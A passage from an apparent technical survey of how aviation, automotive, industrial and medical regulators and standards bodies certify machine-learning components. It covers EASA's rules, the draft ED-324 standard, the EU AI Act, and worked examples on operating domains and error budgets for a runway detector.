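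The operational design domain partly replaces the missing trace from requirement to code. An engineer can check whether a given image of a runway at dusk falls within the declared conditions. EASA calls the domain a proxy for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The proxy is weak because the component can give a wrong answer even for an image well within those conditions. The test results and the error bound for new images have to cover that possibility.

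EASA also limits where applicants may use the process. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as initially accepting only offline supervised learning, and only in components with no items at assurance level A or B. Being a small part of a larger system does not lower a component's assigned level.

### The first proposed rule

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is the text the agency consults on before it changes its rules. This one proposes "detailed specifications", a form of soft law. EASA intends them as a framework for the aviation domains named in the AI Act and, later, for others. The terms of reference for RMT.0742 base the work on Issue 2, so an applicant who has followed that issue should recognise most of the content.

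In Halldale's article, EASA describes the main obligations. Organisations must define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, and keep the datasets independent. Once the system is in service, they must track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that an investigator can follow. A safety-related component may not learn while operating, but the developer can retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. For now, the proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be.

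The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This conflicts with Level 2, where the system takes some actions automatically under human oversight. The association also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system and considers black boxes unsuitable. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, because existing software standards depend on tracing that is not possible in such networks. EASA is more permissive. It seeks equivalent confidence from different evidence and accepts that a model may not be fully understood if other safety measures address the remaining risk.

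Because the proposal covers all of aviation, it does not specify how the new requirements fit with the rules for particular types of aircraft, such as helicopters. EASA left that to a second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Comments on the first had closed in March, and EASA's responses were still pending, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

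### What Proposed Issue 3 adds

On 3 June 2026, EASA released the last concept paper planned under its roadmap, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the guidance allows large language models, under strict limits on criticality.

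The most important new idea for developers of frozen components is "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally assessed the effects of a part's failure without giving credit for accidents the part prevents. Under the proposal, a component shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one grade lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

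The argument for giving credit is that a camera that finds most power lines could save lives on a helicopter with no system for detecting them. The cost of the highest-grade evidence might keep that camera off the market. But the estimate of lives saved depends on how well the camera works, which the evidence was supposed to establish. Pilots might also fly closer to obstacles once they trust the warnings. Proposed Issue 3 partly addresses these problems with "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights and collects data. A developer could count missed lines and false alarms this way, but any changes in pilots' behaviour would appear only once they could see the warnings.

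### The draft industry standard

The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that earlier listed the gaps in existing standards is writing the industry standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE will number ED-324 and SAE will number ARP6983. If EASA and the FAA both recognise it, it could serve the same role for learned components as DO-178C does for software, and applicants could use one set of evidence for both authorities.

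Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which earlier sections called the ML component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines it as a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which the developer treats as a single entity for assurance. The boundary matters because a model rarely works alone. The runway finder may need one program to crop and brighten the image, a network to find the corners of the runway, and another program to turn the corners into a position. An error in the brightening step can spoil the network's output, even if the network hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

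A constituent can contain several conventional software and hardware items, or it can be part of one item. Its life cycle is an extra layer between the system standard and the standards for individual items, which remain unchanged:

- The system safety assessment gives the constituent its functions and assurance level.
- The developer writes the constituent's requirements, designs its architecture, and checks that both are correct and complete.
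- The developer prepares the data and designs, trains and verifies the model.
- The developer describes the model for implementation, after which software engineers follow DO-178C and hardware engineers follow DO-254.
- The developer checks the assembled constituent to confirm that the trained model's performance has survived.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress the last step because an engineer cannot tell from one software item whether it still reproduces the trained model. Each item might pass its own tests while small arithmetic differences add up across all of them.

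The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, and only up to level C or its air traffic equivalents. Developers may not use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. It does not cover human factors or information security. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, so the standard will not support a component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic unless the designers add protection that lowers the component's own level.

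Publication of the standard has been delayed repeatedly. The committee's early roadmap scheduled a first issue for 2022. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and a EUROCAE consultation followed that August. The two organizations then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the group's next meeting on 7 December. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to work without examples for six months.

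The delay affects EASA directly because its rules will need a recognised method of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the timetable was EASA's main concern about the draft. To gain EASA's recognition, the standard must continue to serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover the constituent from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industrial experience.

### Which recommendations the drafts adopted

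Adoption is clearest within EASA. The agency developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean, wrote it into its concept papers, used the special condition to require applicants to follow Issue 1, and based RMT.0742 on Issue 2. EASA's own documents record the later steps. Issue 2 also includes the Daedalean landing aid as a worked example.

Bezzecchi and colleagues name three outside influences on ED-324: the DEEL white paper by Delseny and colleagues; AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety argument about a learned component; and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. They state that the committee considered insights from all three when introducing the draft's main concepts, but they do not attribute any particular concept to any of them.

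The committee probably took the W-shaped process from EASA, which published it with Daedalean in March 2020, before UL 4600 and about a year before the white paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft's W, constituent and learning assurance as aligned with EASA's versions. The draft's separate requirements for data resemble the white paper's proposal to treat the dataset as part of the specification, and its stages resemble those of AMLAS, but neither resemblance establishes where the committee got the idea. Gabreau also co-wrote the white paper and helped lead the committee, and the committee's document editor, David Redman, comes from AVSI, which wrote the earlier list of eight problems.

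Delseny and colleagues suggested requiring less evidence about development when a formal proof covers the finished model's main requirements, but the draft does not seem to include this recommendation. The objectives described in the committee's presentation vary with the effect of a failure on safety, but not with the strength of the final verification. A developer who can prove that a small network is correct may therefore still have to produce the same process records as one who can only test a large network.

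### The FAA's objection

The FAA has a closely related concern that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and supply evidence. The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples assume a component that estimates the distance to a runway.

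| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Average difference from surveyed distances |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The distance it gives in clear air, and in fog it was never designed for |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions in use | Likely error on future approaches |
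| Level of confidence | Quantitative assessment of how good a calculated output is | A range that should contain the true distance 99 per cent of the time |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Shift in the estimate when the image gets one per cent darker |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the data | Images for every permitted distance, angle and light level |

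Most of the measures on the FAA's list concern accuracy, while sensitivity concerns robustness. None measures explainability, which EASA requires for any safety-related application. The definition of unintended behaviour is also narrower than the one software engineers use. For example, a network might learn to find runways by the grass beside them, which nobody intended. As long as the network operates inside its domain, this would show up in the FAA's measures only as error, and only if the data included runways without grass.

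The argument for the FAA's approach is that a process record is weak evidence of how good a particular model is. Two teams could follow every step of the W-shaped process and produce models of very different quality.

An error rate is meaningful only if the test data represent service conditions, and an auditor judges that largely from how the developer collected and separated the data. Completeness is especially hard to check for images. With a few numerical inputs, such as weight, altitude and temperature, a developer can divide their ranges into a grid and check that every cell contains data. Images have far too many possible values for this method, and no accepted substitute exists. The FAA's list therefore suits the simple advisory functions it began with better than functions that use camera images.

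The committee's August 2025 presentation to the FAA comes closest to a reply, although the committee does not present it as one. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, since safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. System-level requirements govern performance and data quality as well as process. The committee also cites the exclusion of online learning and the limit at level C as safeguards against the technology's novelty. It argues that a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or neither. "Correct" here can only mean that the model meets its requirements, including the permitted error rate, because a model with a one per cent error rate will still give wrong answers.

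This reply narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. Under the draft's approach, a developer can still write the FAA's six characteristics into the system requirements, and EASA's process already calls for most of the same measurements. However, the presentation does not commit the committee to those six or specify how much weight they would carry against the process evidence. That matters for a developer with excellent test results but incomplete training records, who would have a better chance of certification under the FAA's approach than under a standard that treats the records themselves as evidence.

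## Standards for road vehicles, industrial equipment and medical devices, and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, no authority has published objectives for learned components as detailed as EASA's. Developers of car vision systems, machine-guarding cameras and diagnostic tools have to combine product law, their sector's safety standards and some general AI standards.

Of these documents, only the laws are binding in themselves. International Standards from ISO and IEC contain requirements, but a company has to meet them only if a law, an authority or a customer requires it. The same applies to technical specifications (TS) and publicly available specifications (PAS), which need less international agreement before publication. Technical reports (TR) are informative and contain no requirements.

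### Road vehicles

Three ISO documents divide the work according to what causes the dangerous behaviour. Take a car that brakes automatically when its camera finds a pedestrian:

- **ISO 26262 (2018)** covers faults. A memory error might corrupt one of the network's weights, so that the car fails to brake.
- **ISO 21448 (2022)** covers insufficient performance without a fault. The camera and computer may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun.
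- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** covers the part specific to AI, such as finding out that the network misses these pedestrians because few of its training images had a low sun.

ISO 21448 fits machine learning better than ISO 26262 because a network's wrong answers usually involve no fault. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun, reduces the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and searches for unknown ones. The remaining risk must then meet an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, which the developer has to choose and justify because the standard does not supply one.

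In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) go through ISO/PAS 8800 clause by clause. They work for NVIDIA, which supplies computers for automated driving. The specification describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, causing an AI error that spreads through the system. The developer's safety analysis must identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in that chain. Datasets must be complete and representative, and the developer must be able to trace each one's required contents back to safety requirements. Once the car is on the road, the manufacturer monitors for anomalies and updates the safety argument after incidents.

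ISO/PAS 8800 also treats explainability as a safety-related property. Priyadershi and colleagues go further and argue that identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents all require explanations that show cause and effect. SHAP, a popular technique, only ranks the model's inputs by influence. In one of their failure cases, the brightness change that had caused the error ranked eighth.

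Their conclusion depends on reading "cause and effect" in the strict statistical sense of what would happen if someone changed the cause, and they acknowledge that other readings would admit more methods. An engineer can also establish a cause without any explanation technique, by darkening test images and counting the extra misses. In their own trial on 1,996 driving clips, a direct comparison of clean and altered clips found an effect for all seven types of alteration, while their causal model found an effect for only three. The specification therefore supports requiring causal analysis, but does not clearly support requiring a particular kind of explanation.

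UL 4600 applies to whole vehicles, and only those that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It also lists the topics the argument must cover, including machine learning and its training data. The safety case can include evidence produced under the three ISO documents. UL 4600 sets no performance thresholds and prescribes no technique, so a robotaxi company has to justify its own. A supplier of a driver-assistance camera would normally use only the ISO documents.

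All four documents are voluntary. Manufacturers follow ISO 26262 in particular because customers, authorities and courts treat it as accepted practice.

### Industrial equipment

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Its general standard, IEC 61508, fits learned components as poorly as DO-178C does. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes how developers might address this poor fit but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

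The report classifies AI in two ways. The technology class expresses how well known methods can assure the model:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but the developer can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

A small decision tree might fall into Class I, but many networks do not, for reasons given in the report's introduction. A model can be transparent and fairly complete if science already explains how the inputs determine the output, but developers often use machine learning where no such explanation exists.

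The usage level expresses how the AI can affect safety. The examples here assume a factory press.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system in operation | A camera network stops the press when it sees a hand |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool helps engineers to write the stop function |
| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | A robot controller moves erratically and makes the safety system act more often |
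| D | Outside the safety system and separated from it | A program predicts when the factory will need more steel |

Levels A and B each have two sublevels, depending on whether the AI can take decisions automatically. Class and level together give a rough idea of the risk. A Class III model that stops the press by itself is the hardest case, but a developer can often avoid it by changing the design. If a conventional light curtain stops the press whenever anything crosses it, the network can control the robot without also having to protect workers' hands from the press.

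If the network must stay in the safety system, ISO/IEC describes several protective designs. A supervisor can keep outputs within safe limits, a detector can switch to a conventional backup, and different models can check one another. The report also covers training methods that improve robustness, resistance to malicious inputs and the degree of explainability. For Class II models, developers derive acceptance criteria for each of three stages in making and running the model. The report sets no general threshold for any of the three properties.

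The successor series, TS 22440, will turn this advice into a specification. Part 1 is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the series. The functional safety committee is also responsible for IEC 61508, so the new requirements have a better chance of fitting the standard that assessors already use.

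The whole series was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. ISO/IEC had closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April. Committee drafts are early versions that can still change considerably.

### Medical devices

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it tells manufacturers what reviewers expect to find in an application. The main document on learned components is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the FDA issued as a draft in January 2025. For a tool that marks suspected tumours on scans, its recommendations on the three properties come to this:

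- **Accuracy.** The manufacturer reports sensitivity (the share of tumours found) and specificity (the share of healthy scans correctly passed), with confidence intervals. It also reports results for relevant groups of patients, on test data independent of the training data.
- **Robustness.** The manufacturer shows that results hold across hospitals and scanners and that repeated measurements agree. It also addresses attacks such as tampering with the training data.
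- **Explainability.** Users receive clear information on what the device does, which data the developer used, how well it performs and where it is weak. The FDA suggests a model card, a short standardised summary.

The FDA emphasises information about the device as a whole more than an explanation of each output. Explanation matters more in deciding whether software counts as a device at all. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, however good its explanations are.

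The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their requirements, published ten principles in January 2025 as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. They include using representative clinical data, keeping training and test sets separate, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. Another principle is to assess the performance of the clinician and the device together. A tumour detector that performs well when tested alone could still do harm if radiologists stop looking carefully at the areas it leaves unmarked.

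Neither document sets a minimum sensitivity. The FDA weighs each device's benefits against its risks for the stated use, and often compares the device with one already on the market. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation is binding and requires software to be repeatable, reliable and adequate for its intended use. The AI Act will add further requirements.

### General standards on robustness and explainability

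Two ISO/IEC publications deal with a single property across all sectors. The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing it. Part 2, an International Standard from 2023, explains how to use formal proofs. It covers four kinds of property:

- stability, meaning that the answer stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs;
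- sensitivity, meaning how far the output moves when the input changes;
- relevance, meaning how much each input contributes to the output;
- reachability, meaning which states a system can get into over several steps.

A developer could use Part 2 to structure a proof that a braking network tolerates a certain loss of brightness. The standard does not specify how much loss the network must tolerate. That amount depends on the product and where people use it.

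TS 6254, published in 2025, is a similar document for explainability. It describes what different groups, such as developers, users and policymakers, might want from an explanation, and which approaches suit each aim at each stage of a system's life. This helps developers choose and justify a technique, but it does not establish whether a particular product needs explanations.

For accuracy, Portail Qualité lists a draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of models that classify, predict quantities, group data or make recommendations.

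### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system has a stand-alone use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The second is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Most diagnostic software falls into the second group because the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess it.

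Developers of products covered by Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, which include medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, will have to comply with the Act's technical requirements directly. Section B includes aircraft, cars and trains. For these, the Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes the sector's own rules, so Articles 13 and 15 do not bind a car maker directly.

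Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The developer must state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and developers may achieve it with backups. This is broader than the robustness of a model, so a network that changes its answer when an image darkens slightly might still be part of a compliant system if a radar serves as a backup. The article deals with malicious inputs separately, under cybersecurity.

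Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and the circumstances that could affect that performance. They must include information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable". A black-box tumour detector could probably comply if its instructions explained what its scores mean and when they are unreliable.

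Neither article sets a numerical limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find the same gap in the other major AI frameworks and propose a remedy modelled on aviation. An authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate whether the model's failure rate is below that limit, without access to its weights.

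The aviation comparison supports only part of this proposal. Aviation's numerical limits apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, not to the error rate of one model. Many products also already have a risk target from their sector's standards, such as IEC 61508 for safety functions in factories. Levy and Perl's objection is strongest against the word "appropriate" in Article 15. Where no other source sets a target, a developer and an assessor can interpret that word differently, and the Act gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

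### The missing European standards

European standards were supposed to make the two articles workable. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary.

The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission announced the listing of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so it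 does not help a developer show that a particular model is accurate enough.

The drafts on accuracy, robustness and transparency have also been reorganised. DIN's 2025 project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, put accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of EN 18229. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency. Accuracy has since moved to Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and DIN opened its German project for that part only on 4 August 2026. Other drafts cover risk management, dataset quality, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. In early December 2026, no harmonised standard covered Article 13 or the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15.

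Outsiders also find the development of EU standards for AI hard to follow. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the committees writing the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

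### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, sets fixed dates for the start of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have linked the start to the availability of standards or other support.

| Systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
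|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |
| Cars and aircraft | Through the sector's own rules | Unchanged |

Fixed dates let companies plan, but the obligations will now apply even if the standards are late again. Developers would then have to interpret Articles 13 and 15 for themselves or rely on Commission guidance.

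The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's, so the technical content should be similar. Until machinery has its own standards on AI, compliance with the AI Act's harmonised standards will count towards meeting these requirements. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Most current standards address components with frozen models, which do not evolve after sale, so it is unclear whether the assessment requirement covers them.

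Medical devices stay in Section A, but the Commission may waive individual AI Act requirements where a sector's law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency has no safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. For example, a program that speeds up a robot arm would remain a safety component if an error could make the arm hit a worker.

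Existing products get an exemption that particularly suits frozen models. If at least one unit of a type was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the manufacturer can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A tumour detector launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 15. This also discourages improvement, because a manufacturer that redesigns a weak model may lose the exemption.

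### Which recommendations these bodies adopted

Most of the documented borrowing is from one official text to another. The AI Act's recitals cite the Commission expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, whose seven requirements include technical robustness and transparency. EASA drew on the same guidelines, which explains some of the similarity between its concept papers and the Act. IMDRF's ten principles revise a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021. TS 22440 keeps the scope of TR 5469, which maps its advice onto IEC 61508.

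The evidence that the research agendas and roadmaps influenced the standards is mostly similarity of content. Delseny and colleagues proposed treating the dataset as part of the specification, and ISO/PAS 8800 has requirements for datasets. They wanted formal proofs where possible, and the second part of ISO/IEC 24029 explains how to organise them. TR 5469 discusses the lack of a prior specification and the limits of test coverage, which the French group also listed among its challenges. Anyone who tries to apply a conventional safety standard to a neural network meets these problems, so the overlap does not show that the committees took their answers from the white paper.

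ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and the AI Act could not have drawn on the published recommendations of the National Academies or the American workshop, which came later than the Act and the two ISO documents, both from 2024. Article 15 of the Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not include the National Academies' more specific idea of benchmarks that grade each scenario by its potential harm.

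Germany's roadmap has a clearer route into the European drafts, because DIN takes part in the European work through a national committee on trustworthiness. The committee could put forward the roadmap's 116 needs, but DIN's participation does not show which of them it did put forward or whether any were accepted at the European level.

### Requirements by sector

| Sector | Document | Status | Accuracy | Robustness | Explainability |
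|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262:2018 | Voluntary standard | No target for a model | Protection against faults | No specific demand |
| Road vehicles | ISO 21448:2022 | Voluntary standard | Remaining risk within the developer's criterion | Analysis and testing of triggering conditions | Hazards traced to triggering conditions |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary specification | Complete and representative data | Analysis of AI errors and their causes | A safety-related property, with no single required technique |
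| Driverless vehicles | UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Argued in the safety case | Argued in the safety case | Argued in the safety case |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Informative | Advice on acceptance criteria | Advice on training, supervision and backups | Discussed as a risk factor |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Draft specification | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| Medical devices, US | FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft of January 2025 | Results with confidence intervals, overall and by group | Consistent results across sites and equipment | Clear information for users |
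| Medical devices, international | IMDRF principles, 2025 | Non-binding | Representative data and a separate test set | Testing in clinically relevant conditions | Clear, essential information for users |
| All | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Part 1 informative, Part 2 a voluntary standard | Not covered | Methods of assessment, without thresholds | Not its subject |
| All | ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Voluntary specification | Not covered | Not covered | Approaches matched to users' aims |
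| EU products in Section A | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Binding law, applies from 2 August 2028 | "Appropriate" level, declared in the instructions | Resilience to errors and faults, with backups allowed | Output that deployers can interpret |
| EU, all high-risk systems | EN 18229 series | Drafts, intended as harmonised standards | Part 4, in development | No harmonised standard yet | Part 2 on transparency, in development |

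## Setting the safety target and the operating conditions

No standard or law sets the error rate allowed for a particular model, so developers work it out for each product, starting from the harm a wrong output could do. In aviation, they assess the hazards, assign an assurance level, write down the operational domain, and then derive requirements for the model.

### From hazards to an assurance level

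*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, goes through these steps for a runway alignment aid. A small neural network reads 12 seconds of flight data and predicts how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change in the next 10 seconds. A cockpit display then shows the pilot a correction towards the runway centreline.

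In the hazard assessment for a model that outputs numbers, Dalla Corte distinguishes loss of function, where no output arrives, from misleading output, where the value is unacceptably far from the truth. An output that freezes at one value is a special case of misleading output.

Losing the alignment guidance is a minor failure, and misleading guidance is a major one. The worse of the two determines the assurance level, which is C. A major failure also has a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, but Dalla Corte follows conventional practice and applies that limit only to random hardware failures. The model therefore needs a separate requirement, and its error rate is meaningful only for stated operating conditions.

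### Writing down the operating conditions

EASA describes the intended operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain, in the narrow sense, applies to the whole system. For the alignment aid, it includes daylight with the sun more than 5° above the horizon, marked concrete runways and no wind shear. The operational design domain applies to the component and lists its input parameters, their ranges and how often the values occur.

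*LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents image datasets for training and testing runway detectors, defines a domain of this kind. The table compares some of its ranges with those of the alignment aid. The threshold is the start of the part of the runway where aircraft may land.

| Component | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detector, *LARD 2.0* | Distance before the threshold | 280 to 6,000 m |
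| | Sideways angle of the approach path | −3° to 3° |
| | Vertical angle of the approach path | −5.2° to −1.8° |
| | Pitch | −15° to 5° |
| | Roll, in the last 2,500 m | −10° to 10° |
| | Yaw, in the last 2,500 m | −18.5° to 18.5° |
| Alignment aid, Dalla Corte | Height above ground | 50 to 3,000 ft |
| | Distance to the threshold | 0 to 10,000 m |
| | Latitude and longitude | Each within 0.05° of the runway's |
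| | Ground speed | 120 to 160 knots |
| | Rate of descent | 200 to 2,000 ft per minute |
| | Direction of travel | Within 15° of the runway's direction |

Engineers have to check the ranges together as well as one by one. In the alignment aid's list, 0.05° of latitude is about 5.6 km, and 0.05° of longitude is never more than that. The helicopter can therefore be at most about 8 km from the runway, although the distance range extends to 10 km. A team collecting data for the last 2 km would be looking for flights that the domain excludes.

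*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) deals with combinations by defining a "generic landing approach cone", the set of all pairs of position and attitude that lie within the ranges of six parameters, which the paper bases on aeronautical standards. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds two conditions for its runway detector that are not ranges: the aircraft must be in the cone of only one runway, and that runway must be fully visible in the image. The definition partly reflects what the image-generation tool can produce. At an airport with closely spaced parallel runways, an aircraft on a normal approach might be in two cones at once, so the detector's domain would not cover it.

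Car makers usually describe a domain through driving scenarios. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) starts from the parameters and sorts the data the component may encounter into categories. Edge cases and corner cases, for example, lie at the limits of the parameters or of their valid combinations. EASA requires a domain for both the system and the component but does not prescribe how to get from one to the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes first describing how people will use the system, then defining its operational domain, dividing its functions among its parts, and deriving the component's domain from the result.

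### How gaps in the domain show up later

If a condition is missing from the operating domain, it will probably be missing from the data too, and the model may perform badly when the condition occurs. Agogino, Brat and colleagues describe this chain of effects in the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024). Poor test results may also force engineers to change the system's operating conditions, which can reopen the safety assessment and the system design.

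The alignment aid has such a gap. Its domain excludes wind shear but gives no range for ordinary wind, and the model has no wind input. Wind appears only later, in the safety analysis, as a source of uncertainty in the output. Dalla Corte proposes adding wind to the learning process, which means returning to data collection and training.

Other gaps come from vague domain boundaries. Agogino and colleagues use the term "novelty" for inputs that the developers have wrongly classed as inside or outside the domain. The alignment aid's domain covers every season and requires marked runways, so it is unclear whether the domain includes a runway whose markings are covered by snow. One engineer might leave such runways out of the data while another assumes that the tests covered them.

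Agogino and colleagues suggest checking that every requirement on the component refers to at least one domain parameter and that every parameter appears in at least one requirement. This check finds mismatches between the requirements and the listed parameters, but it cannot find a condition that nobody listed. Software that compares inputs with the listed ranges during flight has the same limitation.

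A developer can also deliberately narrow the operating domain to exclude conditions in which the model performs poorly. In Dalla Corte's made-up example, an image model has an error rate of 0.3 per cent in daylight with good visibility and 4.8 per cent at night with visibility below a kilometre. The average over all conditions is only about 0.8 per cent because there are few night images. If the error rate in a particular set of conditions exceeds its limit, the developer has to improve the model or exclude those conditions. Exclusion makes the remaining claim easier to prove, but the system then has to recognise the excluded conditions and stop relying on the model when they occur.

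### Accuracy per image and failures per hour

A benchmark score cannot serve as a safety requirement, as the National Academies' comparison of 97.0 per cent accuracy with a 10⁻⁹ error rate shows. The 97.0 per cent is how often a 2019 model recognised the object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

To convert a model's error rate per image into an error rate per hour, the developer needs to know how often the system uses the model. A classifier that gets 3% of images wrong makes an average of 0.03 errors an hour if it judges one image an hour, but 1,080 if it judges ten camera frames a second.

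An ImageNet score also counts all errors equally, so confusing two breeds of dog lowers it as much as overlooking a person would. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies only to errors that cause a catastrophic failure despite the system's other safeguards. Finally, the ImageNet score measures performance on ImageNet's photographs, while the developer needs a figure for the component's own operational domain.

### A runway detector as an example

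In this invented example, a camera-based component finds the runway and shows the pilot where it is. The aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, so the rate per hour equals the rate per approach. An output is misleading if the position is wrong by more than a stated tolerance. An undetected misleading output is a major failure, so the system's rate of such outputs must not exceed 10⁻⁵ per approach.

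Without any protection, the detector itself would have to meet that limit. Suppose that an independent monitor catches 99 per cent of its misleading outputs. Then

P(undetected misleading output) = P(detector misleads) × P(monitor misses it)

10⁻⁵ = 10⁻³ × 0.01

The detector may now give misleading output in at most one in a thousand approaches. If the monitor caught only 90 per cent of the errors, the limit would be one in ten thousand. The developer must prove the monitor's catch rate on the errors this detector actually makes, because a monitor that uses the same camera could fail in the same glare that caused the detector's error. EASA similarly advises developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated.

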